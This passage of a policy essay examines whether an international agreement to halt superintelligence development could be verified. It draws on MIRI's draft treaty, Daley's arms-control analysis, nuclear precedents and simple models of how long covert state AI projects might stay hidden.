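Small AI experiments are the main difficulty for detection. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that around half of the new methods behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. That much equipment draws about 8 kilowatts, as much as a few kitchen ovens, and Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster in the world. However, some important methods show their value only at larger scale, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in big ones.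 A secret research group would therefore eventually want more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

People are the other visible input. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many researchers worldwide could contribute to frontier AI, though counting every software engineer would raise it to tens of millions. He expects that making the research a crime would cut total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. The estimate seems optimistic for a state-run program, whose staff would be breaking the agreement on their government's orders and would not expect to go to prison.

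Scher describes 28 measures and puts the most weight on whistleblowers and intelligence for uncovering secret projects. His model for rewarding informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests short-notice inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a member state has no right to refuse. No government has ever requested one under the convention, so their effectiveness is unproven.

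Scher favors automated checks of known AI companies' code and of what their models are doing. Inspectors could also review the training runs at monitored data centers for unfamiliar methods. If a secret team discovered a better method on a few hidden chips, it would have to do without the largest data centers or risk exposing the discovery there. This review would not stop a team with enough hidden chips to do its own training.

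Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem and expects it to grow as AI systems take over more of the research. Governments would face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring people, but they can monitor only the systems they know about. As long as research needs human experts, a secret project has to recruit from a limited group of people, any of whom could report it. Once AI systems can do the work alone, a violator would need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and inspectors would lose the kind of informant who has revealed much about nuclear programs.

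## The odds of cheating on an AI agreement

A state's chances of getting away with a secret AI project depend on what an agreement forbids, who may inspect, and what happens to a state that breaks the rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement article by article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, modeling parts of it on the NPT. The agreement would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until someone can do so safely, which might take decades.

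The main terms are:

- **Training.** Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- **Chips.** Within 120 days, every cluster with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory.
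- **Research.** Countries would ban research that makes AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect.
- **Suspected sites.** A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.
- **Withdrawal.** A state could leave on 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

The training limit is low. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations.

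The draft agreement's Executive Council would have to approve each short-notice inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the information the agreement's technical staff collect. It would also let any party act alone against a violator, including, as a last resort, by bombing its data centers.

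### What governments have agreed

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and governments had agreed to far less by late 2026. At a summit in September, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping decided to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would also share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The talks involve no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

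Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

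Some legislators want to go further, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligence. But nothing the two leaders have announced limits what either country may build, so there is not yet anything to cheat on.

### The case for optimism

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that inspectors could find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones, in reply to critics who expect China to sign an agreement and then start a secret project. So few companies make advanced chips that inspectors could put cameras in the factories and count components at each stage of production. A diverted batch would then show up as a shortfall in the count, as missing plutonium does in the IAEA's accounts.

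The institute guesses that existing chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape the agreement's controls. States might hide chips before the agreement or assemble this computing power from modified gaming hardware. The institute says nobody knows the true number, but expects it to fall as hidden chips break down.

The two ends of that range imply very different dangers. The draft assumes that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at reduced precision, more than twice its rate at standard precision. At that speed, 500,000 chips would complete 10²⁷ operations in 23 days, while 10,000 would need more than three years. But a violator would also have to install and power the chips. Half a million would draw about 500 megawatts, so keeping each site near the 10 megawatts at which outsiders start to notice would require about 50 sites.

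Optimists also count on the small number of people who can do the work. The institute estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Its gut estimate is that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, progress in training methods would slow to about a third of its current rate. Inspectors could keep track of 500 people. Unlike the NPT, the draft would also protect informants from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum.

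The research ban is the weakest part of this case. The institute has not yet settled on a workable definition of the research it wants to forbid. It expects limits on chips alone to block only about a third of innovations, because many new methods need few chips. It also assumed that people, not AI systems, drive AI research, which was becoming less true by late 2026.

Finally, the institute expects leaders who believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone to accept inspections that no government would tolerate today. If these proved inadequate, it expects the leaders to demand stricter ones and threaten to destroy the data centers of any country that refused. The institute calls this "verification at gunpoint".

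### The case for pessimism

A nuclear violator needs years to build its plants, but an AI violator with enough chips may need only months. By the calculations of Scher and colleagues, an undeclared site would reach the draft's training limit in these times:

| Size of site | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 2 years |

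Crossing the limit would not by itself produce superintelligence, since dozens of existing models are already above it, and nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take. But monthly inspections, which the IAEA considers timely for plutonium, would be far too slow to catch a training run of this size. The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring of declared sites, though this would not detect runs at hidden ones.

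Better training methods would shorten the work further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a model that now takes 10²⁷ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²⁵, and 10,000 hidden chips could train it in six weeks.

A country could also break out openly, by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. The draft leaves those chips in place so that people can keep using existing AI models. Scher and colleagues concede that this shortens the warning other countries would get. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

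In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defense publication War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) considers a weaker agreement that would only require the United States and China to declare large training runs and let each other monitor them. He warns that even this might fail, because monitoring exposes secrets. He draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that arms control is so rare because a state must see enough of its rival's activities to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war.

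Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that the difficulty depends on the technology. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to tell from civilian buildings, so a rival can count them from a distance. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks which one it makes may also learn a company's trade secrets. Daley places AI data centers between the two. They are big enough to see, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computers and which sites do secret work.

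Better analysis does not solve this problem, because tools that find violations in monitoring data can also find secrets in it. A government that fears this will share less. Its rival will then be less sure that the government is complying and will ask for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Iran's refusal to report on its enriched uranium while under threat of attack may be an example, although Iran could also be hiding something.

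Technical experts also cannot settle how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Some inspections were necessary because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Daley expects similar disputes over AI, in which opponents of an agreement could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it.

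Daley wants inspectors to receive only the answer to their question, such as whether a run exceeded the limit. The inspected country could check what information left the building. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Daley differ mainly over how frightened leaders would be. Governments that were frightened enough might tolerate some spying. The nuclear record partly supports the institute, since governments widened inspections after the discovery of Iraq's covert program shocked them in 1991. But that reform took six years, and states could decline it.

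### How long a project can stay hidden

A simple model shows why the length of a project matters so much. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that outsiders are equally likely to discover a secret project at any point in its life and need D years on average to do so. The chance that it stays hidden for T years is then

chance of staying hidden = exp(−T / D)

If D is six years, a ten-year project has a 19% chance of staying hidden and a two-year project has a 72% chance. If stricter monitoring cuts D to one year, the two-year project's chance falls to 14%.

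In the five larger nuclear programs, foreign governments took 9.8 years on average to obtain good evidence. The delay ranged from three years in North Korea to 16 in Libya and Iran. The table uses that average, North Korea's delay, and the two values above.

| Average delay before discovery (D) | 6-month project | 2-year project | 10-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 14% | Under 0.1% |
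| 3 years (North Korea) | 85% | 51% | 4% |
| 6 years | 92% | 72% | 19% |
| 9.8 years (average of five nuclear programs) | 95% | 82% | 36% |

At the average detection delay for nuclear programs, even a ten-year project has a better than one-in-three chance of staying hidden. A six-month project would probably stay hidden even if the average delay, D, were only a year. Outsiders would have to cut D to three months to reduce that project's chance to 14%.

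The average delay in detecting the nuclear programs is a rough guide at best. It leaves out programs that are still secret, so the true average is probably longer. But none of the five programs began under the Additional Protocol, and the draft AI agreement would impose much stricter inspections from the start, which should shorten the delay. The nuclear delays are also counted from the first small experiments, which are far harder to notice than a finished plant.

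The chance of discovery also changes over time. North Korea's program ran for three years before outsiders had good evidence of what it had produced, and then its declaration gave inspectors something to check. An AI agreement would probably bring a similar burst of discoveries in its first months, when states had to declare their chips and inspectors could compare the lists with sales records. A violator that escaped detection during this period with its chips already installed might face a much lower risk afterwards.

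The project's length and visibility are also independent in the model, although both depend on its size. Suppose that doubling the number of chips halves the time needed but also doubles the yearly risk of discovery. A one-year project with D of three years then has the same 72% chance of staying hidden as a two-year project with D of six years. Adding chips to finish sooner improves that chance only if the yearly risk grows more slowly than the number of chips. Around 10 megawatts the risk may well grow faster, so a careful violator would prefer several small sites to one big one.

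### Acting in time

Discovery does not stop a project unless governments act before it finishes. Suppose they need R years to agree on a response and carry it out. They must then discover the project at least R years before its end, and the chance that it succeeds becomes

chance of success = exp(−(T − R) / D), if T is greater than R

For a two-year project with D of one year, an immediate response leaves the cheater a 14% chance of success. A response that takes a year raises it to 37%, and one that takes two years comes too late no matter when the discovery happens. The UN Security Council first sanctioned Iran more than four years after the public learned of Natanz. Daley makes the same point about AI, writing that discovering a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

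The draft is meant to avoid such delays. A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to answer it, and other parties could act before the Executive Council ruled. Those deadlines would shorten R considerably if governments were willing to act on evidence gathered so quickly. But hasty action on poor evidence is dangerous, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed.

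### The size of the prize

Whether cheating is worth the risk also depends on what the violator stands to gain. Let G be the value of success to the violator and L its loss if other governments stop the project. If p is the chance of success, a violator that cares only about the average outcome will cheat when

G / L > (1 − p) / p

Now suppose that governments act at once but stop only some of the projects they discover. The table shows how large the prize must be, as a multiple of the loss, for a two-year project to be worthwhile. It assumes that projects succeed unless governments stop them, and that discovery alone brings no penalty.

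| Average delay before discovery | Governments stop every project they discover | Governments stop half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.4 | 0.76 |
| 6 years | 0.40 | 0.17 |

If governments always stop the projects they discover, cutting the average delay from six years to one makes the required prize sixteen times as large. If they stop only half of them, the same improvement makes it less than five times as large. Better inspections are therefore worth much less if governments do not always act on the findings.

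Technical difficulty also protects the agreement. If a violator thinks its project has only a one-in-ten chance of working, about the success rate of states that tried to hide a nuclear program, the prize must be ten times as large as in the table to make cheating worthwhile. Technical difficulty may have helped against Libya, but a country with leading AI companies would have much better odds of success.

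Much of the disagreement about AI concerns the value of G. North Korea's bombs protect its government but do not let it dominate its neighbors. Daley notes that a large enough lead in AI might give one country a lasting monopoly on power. If so, the gain could outweigh any penalty, and the leading country would have little reason to join an agreement. He thinks an agreement is more plausible if both sides expect any lead to be temporary.

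The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects cheating to have a negative payoff, because superintelligence would probably kill its builders too. A leader who agreed would have no reason to cheat. Leaders might still cheat if they disagree, or if they believe a rival is already cheating and would rather take the risk themselves than let the rival win. The draft agreement tries to reduce this suspicion by letting the United States and China run their own verification efforts alongside the joint one.

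### Why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide

Enforcement of the NPT has mostly meant powerful countries threatening weaker ones. Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for using force against a violator: the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, the 2025 air strikes on Iran, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The United States and China, the countries best able to build superintelligence, both have them and would lead the enforcement of an AI agreement. An American strike on a Chinese data center could start a nuclear war, so China might doubt that the United States would carry one out.

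The draft would oblige parties not to treat a justified strike as provocation or to retaliate. A government under attack would be unlikely to keep that promise, particularly if it denied having cheated. The threat of a strike would be more credible against a smaller country, since the United States and China could act against it together.

Timing also weakens the threat of attack. Israel could end Syria's reactor project by destroying one building, because Syria could not quickly replace it. Bombing a data center would stop a training run, but it would achieve little once the violator had copied the finished model elsewhere. Attackers would therefore have to strike while the evidence was still incomplete. States that understood this would have another reason to scatter and hide their chips.

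Daley adds that some nuclear arms control rested on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other. The Soviet Union and the United States could accept limits because a few extra missiles would not have changed either condition. If a small lead in AI could grow into a decisive one, neither side could safely ignore a small violation. He therefore considers nuclear arms control a useful source of methods for checking AI agreements, but not a model of why states would keep them.

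Scher and colleagues suggest a less violent threat. The United States and China could install switches in each other's declared chip clusters, allowing either country to shut down the other's chips permanently. The switches would reduce the response time to almost nothing and make withdrawal much less attractive. They would also give each government a way to cripple part of the other's economy and give hackers a valuable target, and they would work only on clusters that both governments knew about.
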